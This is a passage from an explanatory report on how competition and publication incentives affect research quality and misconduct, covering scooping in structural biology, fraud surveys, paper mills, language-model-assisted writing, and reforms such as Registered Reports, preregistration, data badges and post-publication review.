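The survey also covered nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology. Of nearly 100,000 scientists contacted, 8,237 completed it, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to respond. When a rival was likely, the expected time was shorter in every field, and the score for precautions was lower in ten of the eleven groups (the nine other fields and two samples of structural biologists).

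Structural biologists reacted to a rival much as other scientists did, but they were unusually likely to expect one on a promising project. They put the chance of a rival at 72% for projects they expected to publish in a leading journal and 57% for those they expected to publish in a middling one. The difference was smaller in other fields, so the tendency for the most important work to be the most rushed is probably weaker there.

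### What the haste cost

Haste matters less if someone improves the work later, and other scientists did solve many of these proteins again. This closed about three quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. Hill and Stein estimate that racing made the first version of a promising structure appear only about four months sooner.

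The estimate of waste assumes that the later, better structure cost about as much as one careful job would have cost at the start, so the money spent on the first structure was unnecessary. Replacing a structure costs roughly $120,000. Under the strictest definition, scientists have deposited 18,963 improved repeats since 1971, which puts the waste at $2.3 billion. Counting all 54,816 repeats raises it to $6.6 billion. Varying the cost per structure as well gives a range of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

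Hill and Stein call their estimate conservative because it leaves out the cost of delays to later research, such as drug development. But they also attribute every repeat they count to racing, and scientists may solve a protein again because their equipment has improved or to see how it binds to another molecule. The first structure was also of some use in the meantime. The lower figures are therefore more believable, though still large for a single field.

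### How much the loser forfeits

How much scientists hurry should depend on what they lose by coming second. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein identify 1,611 races in which the losing team had already deposited its structure confidentially when the winning team's structure became public. In 2013, for example, teams in Irvine and Leiden deposited nearly identical structures of the same enzyme complex a week apart. The Irvine team published first, in *Science*, and its paper received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden team's paper, in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*, received 39.

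The 21% citation penalty means the loser receives about 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Most of the penalty comes from publishing in a less prominent journal, since it fell to 4% after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal. The penalty also grows with delay, from no difference in citations when the two structures came out within a month of each other to half as many for the loser when the gap was eight months.

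Structural biologists in a survey greatly overestimated both the risk of being scooped and the citation penalty. The 822 respondents put the chance that a rival would scoop a finished project before publication at 27%. The actual rate in the archive was 3%, or 8% for projects most like the one described in the survey question. Respondents also expected a scooped paper to receive 59% fewer citations than the paper that beat it.

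The table applies these figures to the simplified race described earlier, with the same invented numbers for everything except the runner-up's reward.

| What researchers believe about coming second | Runner-up's reward, compared with the winner's | Quality at publication |
|---|---|---|
| The winner takes everything | 0% | 50% |
| What structural biologists expect | 41% | 59% |
| What the citation data show | 79% | 71% |
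| Nothing is lost | 100% | 80% |

A winner-takes-all model therefore overstates how much scientists should hurry, but scientists act on what they believe. If they learned the true penalty for being scooped, and that the risk of it was only a third of what they had feared, quality in this example would rise from 59% to 77%. Publishing accurate figures might do almost as much good as ending competition for priority, with far less effort.

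Scientists may be less mistaken than they look, however. The archive doesn't show rivals whose papers overlap with theirs in something other than the protein's structure. Citations to a single paper also don't measure damage to careers. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices 34% fewer, so losing harms a young scientist more than the table suggests.

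Reputation also affects who gets the credit. When a well-known laboratory competes with a little-known one, the well-known laboratory receives 65% of the pair's citations if it wins and 54% if it loses. The little-known laboratory receives 46% if it wins and 35% if it loses. Each gains 11 percentage points by winning, so reputation doesn't seem to free well-known laboratories from the pressure to hurry.

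Structural biologists once had an informal custom of ending a race when one team announced that it had crystallised a protein. Other teams usually then left that team to solve the structure. Teams could still compete at crystallisation, where success was uncertain and several attempts made it more likely, and the winner could then take time over the model. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

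### Laboratory games

Experimenters can manipulate competition more easily in a game than in real science. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) tested 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles and could uncover one tile per second to see whether it was yellow or blue. At any point the student could guess the majority colour and move on to the next grid. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

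Uncovering more tiles makes a guess more likely to be right. If every arrangement of colours is equally likely, a player who guesses yellow after seeing three yellow tiles and no blue ones has a 74% chance of being right. After six yellow tiles and one blue, the chance is 88%.

Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student, and neither won nor lost points on a grid that student had already guessed correctly. A player who guesses first, with an 80% chance of being right, earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. If the earlier student is right 90% of the time, a player who waits until they are 95% sure, and so guesses second, earns 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.09 points on average, because the second guess counts only when the earlier student was wrong.

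Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately. In a pilot with 47 students, the difference was about four tiles, with an uncertainty range from about half a tile to more than seven. These students played the same set of grids as their rival, however long that took, so they could not gain by fitting in more attempts, as Heesen's hurried scientist can. The rivalry itself must therefore have made them guess sooner.

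Tiokhin and Derex also tested whether competition could help by making people work faster. Half the students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could beat a rival by working faster instead of guessing on less evidence. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that competition made these students work faster, but the result was inconclusive. Other laboratory experiments have found that competition increases effort.

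*Decisions from Experience: Competitive Search and Choice in Kind and Wicked Environments* (2020) reports a larger effect in another sampling game, with 277 players. Players took 14 samples on average when searching alone but four under competition, where their choices were worse overall. A brief search may still be efficient for a player under competition, according to the paper. In science, however, much of the harm from a wrong answer falls on other people.

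### How far the findings generalise

The tendency to hurry when a rival may finish first is probably widespread. Scientists in ten fields reported it, and students hurried for small sums of money even with no scientific reputation at stake. The harm found in structural biology is much less likely to be the same size in other fields.

Structural biologists mostly agree on which unsolved proteins matter, so they tend to converge on the same ones. In a field where nobody can predict which questions will matter, promising projects would attract fewer rivals. The penalty for coming second is also larger in structural biology, where two structures of one protein are close substitutes, than in economics, where two studies of the minimum wage that use different data can both make a contribution. It may be harsher in pure mathematics than in experimental fields, because a second proof of a theorem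 adds less than a second experiment.

The harm from haste may also differ between fields. A low-resolution structure is often blurred rather than false, and anyone can look up how blurred it is. A hurried psychologist might test too few people or leave an error in the code, and readers may never find out. Structural biologists seem to cut corners even though their colleagues can see the result, so the temptation could be greater where quality is hidden. But Hill and Stein did not measure how many findings were false, and their figures can't show whether haste cancels the benefit of spreading scientists across different methods.

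Haste also does more harm when the work is hard to repair. Around 1960 the ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. If he had rushed it out with half as many species, others could have added the rest without repeating his work. By contrast, in AstraZeneca's trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, some volunteers received half doses by mistake, probably because of time pressure. Correcting that would have meant recruiting new volunteers and starting again.

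Hill and Stein don't conclude that science should be less competitive. Competition may bring out more effort and attract more talented people, and they measured neither effect. Their comparison shows how well laboratories solved the proteins they chose, but not how many proteins would have gone unsolved if nobody had wanted to be first.

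## Evidence on whether pressure to publish causes misconduct

Structural biologists who fear competition from a rival publish lower-quality structures, but they don't fabricate them. Many critics of credit incentives think that pressure to publish also drives scientists to cheat. This is harder to test, because institutions catch very few of those who fabricate data. US authorities have confirmed fraud by between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 scientists, depending on the counting method. Surveys suggest that the true rate is hundreds of times higher.

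### What scientists admit

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) combined the results of surveys, mostly of American researchers. About 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and up to 34% admitted other questionable research practices. In surveys that asked about colleagues, 14% of respondents said they knew of one who had falsified data. Several people may report the same colleague, so the share of scientists who falsify data may be lower than 14%. But 2% is probably too low, because people who have cheated have good reason to lie about it or ignore the survey.

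The largest recent survey, *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022), covered researchers in every field at Dutch universities and university hospitals. It received 6,813 completed questionnaires, and the response rate was 21% at the eight institutions where it could be calculated reliably. An estimated 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data in the previous three years, 4.2% had falsified it, and 8.3% had done at least one of the two.

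About half the respondents (51%) frequently engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices. Some of these, such as poor supervision and inadequate note-taking, need not bias a result. But 17.5% often left valid negative studies unpublished, and 17% often said too little about their studies' flaws. *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?* (Schneider, Allum and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers in five countries and similarly found that many had used questionable practices, but not systematically.

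The Dutch survey used a technique called randomised response to protect people who admitted fraud. In a simple version, each respondent secretly rolls a die and answers yes on a one, no on a six, and truthfully on anything else. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission, but researchers can estimate the rate of cheating from the share of respondents who say yes. If 8% have cheated, about 22% should say yes. This makes it safer to be honest, but the estimate depends heavily on respondents following the instructions. If nobody had cheated but 16% of respondents had ignored the die and answered yes or no at random, 22% would also have said yes.

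### Pressure and self-reported misconduct

In a survey of Dutch researchers, those who felt more pressure to publish admitted more questionable practices. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived pressure went with 1.22 times the odds of frequently using at least one of them, which would raise the share from 51% to about 56%. For fabrication and falsification the figure was 1.09, with an uncertainty range from 0.75 to 1.59. That range is too wide to show whether pressure has no effect on fraud or a larger effect than it has on questionable practices. Fear of detection had a clearer link with fraud. The odds of fabrication or falsification were more than a third lower among respondents who thought reviewers were more likely to notice bad practice.

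Even the link with questionable practices is weak evidence that pressure causes them, because the same people reported both in one questionnaire. Researchers who use such practices may blame pressure to excuse themselves. Those whose experiments keep failing may feel more pressure and also be more tempted to make their results look better. People who are frank about their own bad practice may also be frank about feeling stressed.

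Comparing career stages doesn't support the pressure hypothesis either. Postdocs and assistant professors reported the most pressure, but an estimated 7.3% of them had committed fraud, compared with 8.9% of junior researchers and 8.9% of senior professors. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Smaller surveys leave the question open. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey of 244 researchers in Ethiopia, linked pressure to misconduct, but the estimated increase in the odds ranged from almost nothing to tenfold. Supervisors or colleagues can also directly pressure someone to cheat, though this seems to be rare. In *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*, 1.5% of Norwegian PhD candidates reported pressure to commit serious misconduct.

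### Retractions and exaggerated results

Two large studies examined scientists' publications rather than their self-reports. *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage* (Fanelli, Costas and Larivière, 2015) covered 611 retracted papers and 2,226 corrected ones. It treated corrections as a sign of integrity because authors often volunteer them to fix minor mistakes, whereas journals usually retract papers because of misconduct. It compared each paper's author with authors who had published neighbouring papers in the same journal.

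In *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017) used 3,042 meta-analyses, each combining many studies of one question, to examine what kinds of author tended to report larger effects than others studying the same question. The table shows whether the results supported the main predictions.

| Who should be at greater risk | Retractions | Exaggerated effects |
|---|---|---|
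| Authors in countries that pay cash for papers | Higher risk in one of two main analyses | No clear difference |
| Authors in countries where papers decide careers | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Authors in countries where papers decide universities' funding | Lower risk in one of two main analyses | Lower risk |
| Authors who publish a lot | Lower risk in one of two main analyses | No link, or lower risk |
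| Authors with many citations | Lower risk | No link, or lower risk |
| Authors early in their careers | Higher risk | Higher risk, clearest for last authors |

The prediction about productive authors failed, and highly cited authors were also more likely to correct their papers. This fits poorly with Smaldino and McElreath's argument, because the labs that publish most in their model are the careless ones. Retractions were also less common in countries with legal structures for handling misconduct. The threat of investigation may deter misconduct there, since uncovering more fraud would probably have led to more retractions.

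But productivity is a poor measure of pressure, because the researchers under the most pressure may be those with few papers. The higher risk early in a career fits both this explanation and Heesen's model of fraud. However, the study of retractions found no significant evidence that the link between output and retractions depended on career stage.

Neither study can detect a pressure that affects everyone equally, because if all the studies of a question exaggerate, none will stand out. The 2017 study found that small studies were by far the most important source of exaggeration, accounting for about 27% of the variation in results. In Higginson and Munafò's model, career incentives make small studies attractive. Credit could therefore cause a lot of exaggeration even if prolific authors are no worse than their colleagues.

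### Cash bonuses and promotion rules

Evidence against cash bonuses is stronger. Before China's government banned the practice in 2020, many Chinese universities paid researchers for papers in international journals. The lowest-ranking universities paid an average of $1,661 for an article in *PLOS ONE*, more than four times what the top universities paid. Some institutions paid up to $165,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*.

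*Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?* (Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues, 2022) is the best study of the link between bonuses and misconduct. It used duplicated images instead of retractions as a sign of possible fraud, since a biologist who wants to fake an experiment can reuse a picture from another one, perhaps after rotating or altering it. The study compared 293 *PLOS ONE* papers that contained such duplications with 586 that didn't, matching them by the first author's country.

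In China and South Korea, the two countries in the sample with cash bonuses for publications, the risk of duplications was higher for authors who were highly cited or worked at lower-ranked universities. It also rose with productivity among early-career authors. The other countries did not show this pattern, and their highly cited authors were at lower risk. An earlier study of the same data, *Testing Hypotheses on Risk Factors for Scientific Misconduct*, found that duplications were more common in countries with cash bonuses and less common in countries that rewarded publications with career advancement.

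This is what we would expect if bonuses encourage fraud, but it rests on only two countries, which differ from the rest in more than their bonuses. A more direct test, comparing the three official tiers of Chinese universities, was inconclusive. Universities in the lowest tier paid the most for a *PLOS ONE* paper, but their authors were not at significantly higher risk. Duplicated images can also be innocent. When another journal investigated 59 papers with duplications, it concluded that only two showed an intention to deceive. The 2022 study partly addressed this problem by focusing on the duplications most likely to be deliberate.

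Promotion rules can create a similar temptation. Chinese hospitals have often required doctors to publish research to win promotion, even when their main job is treating patients. In a 2022-2023 survey of medical residents in southwest China, 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let others write papers for them or written papers for others. This suggests a large market for authorship, though the question was broad enough to include ghostwriting for a friend, and the answers don't prove that promotion rules were to blame.

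### Paper mills

Businesses known as paper mills supply this market with mass-produced papers, many of them fabricated. A customer who needs a publication for a degree or a promotion can buy a finished manuscript or a place in its author list, and a broker may arrange for a cooperative editor to accept the paper. The journal usually has to be in a major index such as Scopus or Web of Science, because many employers count only papers in indexed journals.

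In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) found traces of each part of this trade. At *PLOS ONE*, they identified 45 editors who had accepted suspiciously many papers that were later retracted or criticised, or who had suspicious publishing ties to other such editors. These 45 made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its articles, but 30% of its retracted articles. More than half of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

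The team also mapped 2,213 papers that shared images with one another. The papers fell into clusters, and those within a cluster tended to come from the same few publishers at around the same time, as one would expect if paper mills produce papers in batches. Journals had retracted only about a third of the 2,213 papers.

One broker, the Academic Research and Development Association, advertised guaranteed publication in 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. When Scopus dropped several of these journals, the broker replaced them with others. Some of the papers were far outside their journals' subjects, including one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

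The number of suspected paper-mill products has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole doubles about every 15 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent growth may come from people looking harder, but they also say experts believe most paper-mill products remain undetected. Journals have retracted only 29% of the suspected papers that the team could trace.

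Paper mills seem to prefer some topics to others. Retraction rates reached about 4% for research on cancer and microRNAs, short molecules that help regulate genes, but about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Corrections were about equally common in both fields, so ordinary carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference.

### How language models change the price of a paper

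Paper mills used to need people to write their papers. In *Confronting the inevitable*, a letter responding to Richardson and colleagues, Singer (2025) argues that text generators are pushing the cost of producing another fraudulent paper towards zero, while peer review remains expensive. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mill spends $500 writing each manuscript and journals accept one in five, so each published paper costs $2,500 to write. If a language model cut the cost of a manuscript to $10, each published paper would cost only $500 even if journals accepted one in fifty.

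Honest scientists can write more papers too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online, usually before peer review. They searched abstracts for wording typical of a language model and compared authors' output before and after their first paper with such wording. Relative to similar authors who had not adopted a model, output rose by 36% in a repository mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% in one for biology, and 60% in one for the social sciences and law. Researchers in Asia with Asian names had the largest increases, probably because writing in English had taken them more time.

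The study doesn't establish that the models caused these increases. Authors can be identified as adopters only when they post a paper, so the recorded date of adoption may fall at the start of a period that would have been busy anyway. But the data end in June 2024, and models have improved so much since then that the effect may now be larger.

More papers don't necessarily mean worse papers, but quality has become harder to judge. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without a language model, but less likely if they were written with one. The same was true of preprints with more promotional language. Reviewers can no longer rely on polished writing as a rough sign of care. There were also benefits, since authors who adopted language models cited newer and slightly less famous work.

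Tools that help scientists write faster could also increase the rewards for careless scientists who run small studies, by the same logic as in Tiokhin and colleagues' simulations. Suppose a study takes one day per participant and 60 days to write up. Cutting the sample from 100 people to 50 lets a scientist publish 45% more papers. If writing takes only 10 days, the same cut allows 83% more.

So far, more writing does not seem to have transformed research itself. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined the topics, structure and language of about 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and reached the conclusion in its title.

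### Which kinds of misconduct credit explains

The evidence linking credit to misconduct is strongest for bought papers. Someone who pays to be listed as an author of research they had no part in is paying for the rewards of publication, and can't be lying to protect what they believe is true. There is also reasonable evidence that cash bonuses encourage image manipulation, and weaker evidence that pressure to publish encourages questionable practices.

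The evidence that pressure causes researchers to fabricate their own data in countries without cash bonuses is poor. Fanelli and his colleagues distinguish pressure from badly designed rewards, which they think include cash bonuses. But a scientist under little pressure may still want credit, as Diederik Stapel did when he was already a full professor. Nearly all scientists work for credit to some extent, so comparing those under more and less pressure can't show how much fraud there would be if none of them cared about credit. Employers who demand fewer papers should shrink the market for fake ones, but they may not stop scientists like Stapel from fabricating data.

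## Reforms to how papers are judged

Editors and reviewers control much of the credit that scientists compete for, because employers look at where papers appeared. Several reforms try to change what editors and reviewers reward, or when they decide on a paper.

### Registered Reports

At most journals, reviewers see a study only after it is finished, so they know whether the result was exciting. Registered Reports aim to reduce publication bias and the questionable practices it encourages by having reviewers assess a study before its results are known. According to *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*, a chapter of an online textbook, the journal *Cortex* introduced the format, and an open letter in the *Guardian* promoted it in 2013.

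In the first stage, authors submit their question and proposed methods before they have any results. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the methods could answer it, and they can ask for a larger sample while there is still time to collect one. If the plan passes, the editor promises to publish the paper whatever the study finds. In the second stage, the authors run the study and submit the full paper. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan, labelled any unplanned analyses and drew conclusions that the data support. They can still reject the paper if the study was badly run, but not because the result was null.

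Registered reports make negative results publishable, which removes most of what careless labs gain in Smaldino and McElreath's model. They should also discourage the rushed work that Heesen describes, because reviewers decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary articles in psychology. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the Registered Reports.

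Scientists choose which format to use, and this probably explains part of the gap. Someone who doubts a famous finding has good reason to test it in a Registered Report, and many early Registered Reports were replications of this kind. But this choice can't explain the 96%. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true and every study had a power of 0.8, only 80% of the results would be positive, and typical power in psychology is much lower. Authors or journals must have been selecting results. The 44% for Registered Reports is believable, since studies with a power of 0.8 would produce it if about half the hypotheses were true.

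Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers drawn from 29 Registered Reports and 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. The Registered Reports scored higher on all 19 criteria. They led by most on the rigour of their methods and analysis, according to The Publication Plan's *Are Registered Reports living up to expectations* (2021). Reviewers considered the two kinds of paper about equally creative and novel, although some scientists had feared that the format would discourage original work.

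Self-selection is a bigger problem here. Careful scientists are probably more willing to have their plans reviewed, and they might have written better papers in any format. Brian Nosek, who co-wrote the study, also runs the Center for Open Science, which promotes Registered Reports. A randomised trial would deal with self-selection, and *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (Nosek et al., 2022) asked the US National Science Foundation to fund one.

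A dishonest scientist could run the study first and then submit the plan as if it were new. This is risky because reviewers often ask for changes to the methods, and the scientist would then have to repeat the study or lie about it. Exaggerating the importance of the question, as grant applicants do, is less risky. Authors no longer need an exciting result to get published, but they still have some incentive to find one because it can bring more citations and press coverage.

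### Preregistration

Preregistration is easier than a Registered Report because nobody has to approve the plan. Scientists file a dated plan in a public registry before they see the results. The aim is to stop them from choosing their outcomes and analyses afterwards. If a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one will be statistically significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the researchers must name one main outcome in advance, the chance that it will be significant is 5%.

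*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

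Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success, not far from the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop. The later trials were no more likely to test a treatment against an active drug instead of a placebo. Unpublished failures can't explain the drop either, since journals publish nearly all trials of this size, and missing failures would have made the results look better. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials.

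A change in what the trials measured doesn't explain the decline. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's list, the share that found a benefit fell from seven of 14 to one of 21 among trials whose main outcomes were events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The other trials used a main outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which treatments can often improve without saving lives. They made up 16 of the 30 earlier trials but only four of the later ones.

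The timing is a stronger objection to the claim that registration caused the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened to the public, so their researchers can't have registered them at the outset. The researchers may still have declared their outcomes before seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish a cause.

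*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compared preregistered and unregistered randomised trials published in leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles. Economists can preregister a trial by filling in a short form, and attaching an analysis plan is optional. Of the 83 preregistered articles, 44 had one.

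The team looked for selective reporting by counting results just above and just below the 5% significance threshold. Preregistration alone made almost no difference to the share of these borderline results that were significant, but among preregistered trials, that share was about ten percentage points lower when the authors had also filed an analysis plan. The team also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a nonsignificant one.

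| Randomised trials in economics | Articles | How many times likelier a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered without an analysis plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with an analysis plan | 44 | 1.38 |

Economists decide for themselves whether to write a plan, and those with nothing to hide may be more willing to, so we can't conclude that plans work and registration alone doesn't. The difference in borderline results also disappeared when Brodeur and colleagues compared trials that had plans with trials that were not registered at all. They had not preregistered this part of their analysis and describe it as exploratory.

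They also found how authors get around preregistration. Some registrations named an outcome as vague as "health outcomes", which would let the authors report almost anything. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles used outcomes missing from the registration, and in eight articles none of the main estimates used a registered outcome.

Scientists have a reason to register even a plan that doesn't constrain them, because readers give them credit for it. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 519 researchers, 86% of whom had preregistered at least one study. Their main motives were to signal credibility and meet journals' requirements. When reviewing papers, 70% check the registration at least some of the time, so a vague plan may well go unnoticed. Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might stop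 being a sign of reliable work if journals made them compulsory, since people who now avoid writing one would write whatever met the rule.

### The retraction of a paper on rigorous methods

In November 2023 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a paper by Protzko and colleagues that seemed to show that such reforms work. Four laboratories had used large samples, preregistration and open materials to study 16 new findings, then repeated one another's work. They reported that 86% of the replications succeeded and that the average effect was 97% as large as in the original laboratory's main test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. Nosek was a co-author, and his organisation, the Center for Open Science, announced the result in a post titled *The reforms are working*, which now begins with a note that the paper has been retracted.

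The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. According to its notice, the authors had misstated what the project was designed to test, wrongly said that they had preregistered the analyses behind the claim in the paper's title, chosen some measures and analyses after they knew the data, and reported the data incompletely.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer, whose critique prompted the investigation, explain in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the project originally set out to test whether merely studying a phenomenon makes its effect shrink. That would have contradicted the known laws of nature, and the data did not support it. The project's researchers moved most of these null results to a supplement and wrote the paper about replicability instead.

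The design could not have shown that rigorous methods caused the high replication rate anyway, because all four laboratories used them, leaving no comparison group. The laboratories had also picked their findings after pilot studies. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024), a computer scientist who reviewed the case for the journal, describes looking for the preregistrations that the paper said existed for these pilots and finding only a handful.

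The retraction shows that people who know all about selective reporting can still do it when the result suits them, and that reviewers can miss it. It doesn't show that large samples or preregistration fail to help. Preregistration was useful here because the critics could compare the published paper with the plan in the project's public files.

### Badges for open data

Other scientists can check a result more easily if they have the data, but preparing data for strangers takes time and earns little credit. In January 2014 the journal *Psychological Science* began printing a small badge on papers whose authors had put their data in a public repository.

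Kidwell, Lazarević and colleagues (2016), in *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices*, compared papers from before and after the journal introduced badges. The share that reported open data rose from 2.5% to 22.8%, and reached 39% in the first half of 2015. In four comparison journals without badges, it fell from 3.3% to 2.1%. All 46 papers with a badge had data at the stated address, and 38 had complete data. Of the 37 papers in the comparison journals that pointed to data online, only 15 had any there, and six had complete data.

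This is impressive, but only one journal adopted the badges, and anything else that changed there in 2014 could have contributed. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* (Rowhani-Farid, Aldcroft and Barnett, 2020) therefore tested badges in a randomised trial at a medical journal. The researchers emailed authors about sharing data while their papers were under review, and offered a random half of them a badge for doing so. Authors shared data for two of the 57 papers in the badge group and two of the 54 in the other group.

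The trial was too small to settle whether badges increase sharing. Its uncertainty range runs from a tenth of the odds of sharing without a badge to nine times those odds. At the upper end, badges would have raised sharing from 4% to about 26%, roughly the average that *Psychological Science* reached. The trial also tested a private offer made late in the process, which authors may ignore. Seeing badges repeatedly on colleagues' papers may have more effect, because it could make sharing feel normal. Medical researchers also often can't publish patients' records, even if they want a badge.

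Rowhani-Farid and colleagues cite other evidence that the effect is limited. The rise at *Psychological Science* stopped in 2016, and at the journal *Biostatistics* badges were associated with only a 7.6% increase in data sharing and no increase in code sharing.

Authors can earn a badge with data that nobody else can use. *Incentivising research data sharing*, a review of the evidence, describes an attempt to reproduce the numbers in 25 badged papers from *Psychological Science*. The checkers reproduced them for nine papers without the authors' help and for another six with it. The main obstacle was that authors had not explained their analyses clearly. A badge also can't show whether the data are genuine, although fabricated data are easier to detect once they are public.

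### Protection for scooped authors

Journals can reduce the pressure to rush by accepting papers from teams that come second. Since 2018 *PLOS Biology* has considered papers submitted up to six months after a rival published similar findings. The biology journal *eLife* has promised not to reject a paper because a rival's came out during review.

Hill and Stein's data suggest how much this could achieve, because most of the citation penalty for losing a race came from publishing in a less prominent journal. If every loser could publish in a journal as good as the winner's and lost only the remaining 4% of citations, quality in the simplified race described earlier would rise from 71% to 78%, almost what a researcher without a rival would achieve.

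That estimate is optimistic. A promise from *PLOS Biology* doesn't help much if a scientist hoped to publish in *Science*, and a scientist who is scooped may still miss out on prizes and invitations. Scientists also exaggerate the penalty for being scooped, so the policy will get them to take more time only if they know about it and trust it. There seems to be no good measurement of whether it has changed how long anyone spends on a study.

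When a study takes only a few weeks, someone could read a new paper, copy the study and submit their own version within six months. If they collect new data honestly, the result is a quick replication, which most fields need more of. But the rule also increases the reward for inventing data to match a newly published finding, a fraud that is unlikely to be exposed if the finding is true.

### Publishing before review

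Heesen and Bright go much further in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), arguing that scientists should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would post their work online when they thought it was ready, and colleagues would review it afterwards. Journals could still exist, but they would choose the best of the work already posted.

Heesen and Bright point out that review before publication delays results by months or years, and that scientists spend a great deal of time reviewing papers and revising their own to satisfy reviewers. They find little good evidence that this sorts sound papers from flawed ones better than readers would later. Their proposal could also help more null results get published, though researchers would still have to find the time to write them up.

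Reviewers may deter careless work even if they catch only some of it. When journals publish everything, the hurried scientist in the worked example aims for a 33% chance that a result will replicate. If reviewers stopped half of all flawed papers and let every sound one through, the scientist would aim for 48%. But rejected authors usually try another journal. If they can try three journals in all, and each set of reviewers judges independently, a flawed paper has an 87.5% chance of being accepted somewhere, and the scientist aims for only 37%. So review probably improves incentives, but not by much unless rejected papers are hard to publish elsewhere.

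Heesen and Bright take two other objections more seriously. The first is that people outside a field use peer review as a rough guarantee, and without it they could find it harder to tell a serious paper from a worthless one. Early studies of hydroxychloroquine show how much harm such mistakes can do, though peer review does not reliably prevent them. The second is that famous scientists would get even more attention. Readers faced with too many unsorted papers may choose by the author's name, whereas a reviewer who doesn't know the name has to judge the work.

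*eLife* has tried a compromise since January 2023. Its editors still decide which papers to send for review, but they no longer accept or reject papers after review. The journal publishes every reviewed paper along with the reviews and a short assessment of the importance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. The assessment uses standard terms, such as "compelling", "solid", "incomplete" and "inadequate" for the evidence. Authors can then revise the paper or leave it as it is.

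The experiment has shown that a well-known journal can publish papers alongside frank criticism of them. Its effect on the papers' reliability is unclear, because authors were not assigned to the model at random and those who dislike it can submit elsewhere. Some of the journal's editors opposed the change, partly because they feared the journal would lose prestige.

They had some reason to worry. In late 2024 Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, objected to *eLife*'s practice of publishing papers whatever the reviewers thought of the evidence. The journal agreed to submit for indexing only papers whose evidence its reviewers had rated at least "solid", and it lost its impact factor, the average citation count that many employers use to rank journals. An author whose employer counts only indexed papers now risks getting no credit for an *eLife* paper if the reviewers find its evidence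 weak. Authors who submit to other journals can withdraw a criticised paper and try somewhere else, and readers may never see the criticism.

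## Reforms to hiring, funding and bonuses

Editors can agree to publish null results and scooped papers, but employers and funders largely decide how much those papers help a career. Smaldino and McElreath therefore argued that removing the rewards for poor methods would do more good than issuing more guidelines. Those rewards are strong where jobs are scarce. In anthropology, about five people earn doctorates for every tenure-track post that opens. In Canada, newly hired assistant professors of cognitive psychology averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016.

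### Why better journals may not produce better laboratories

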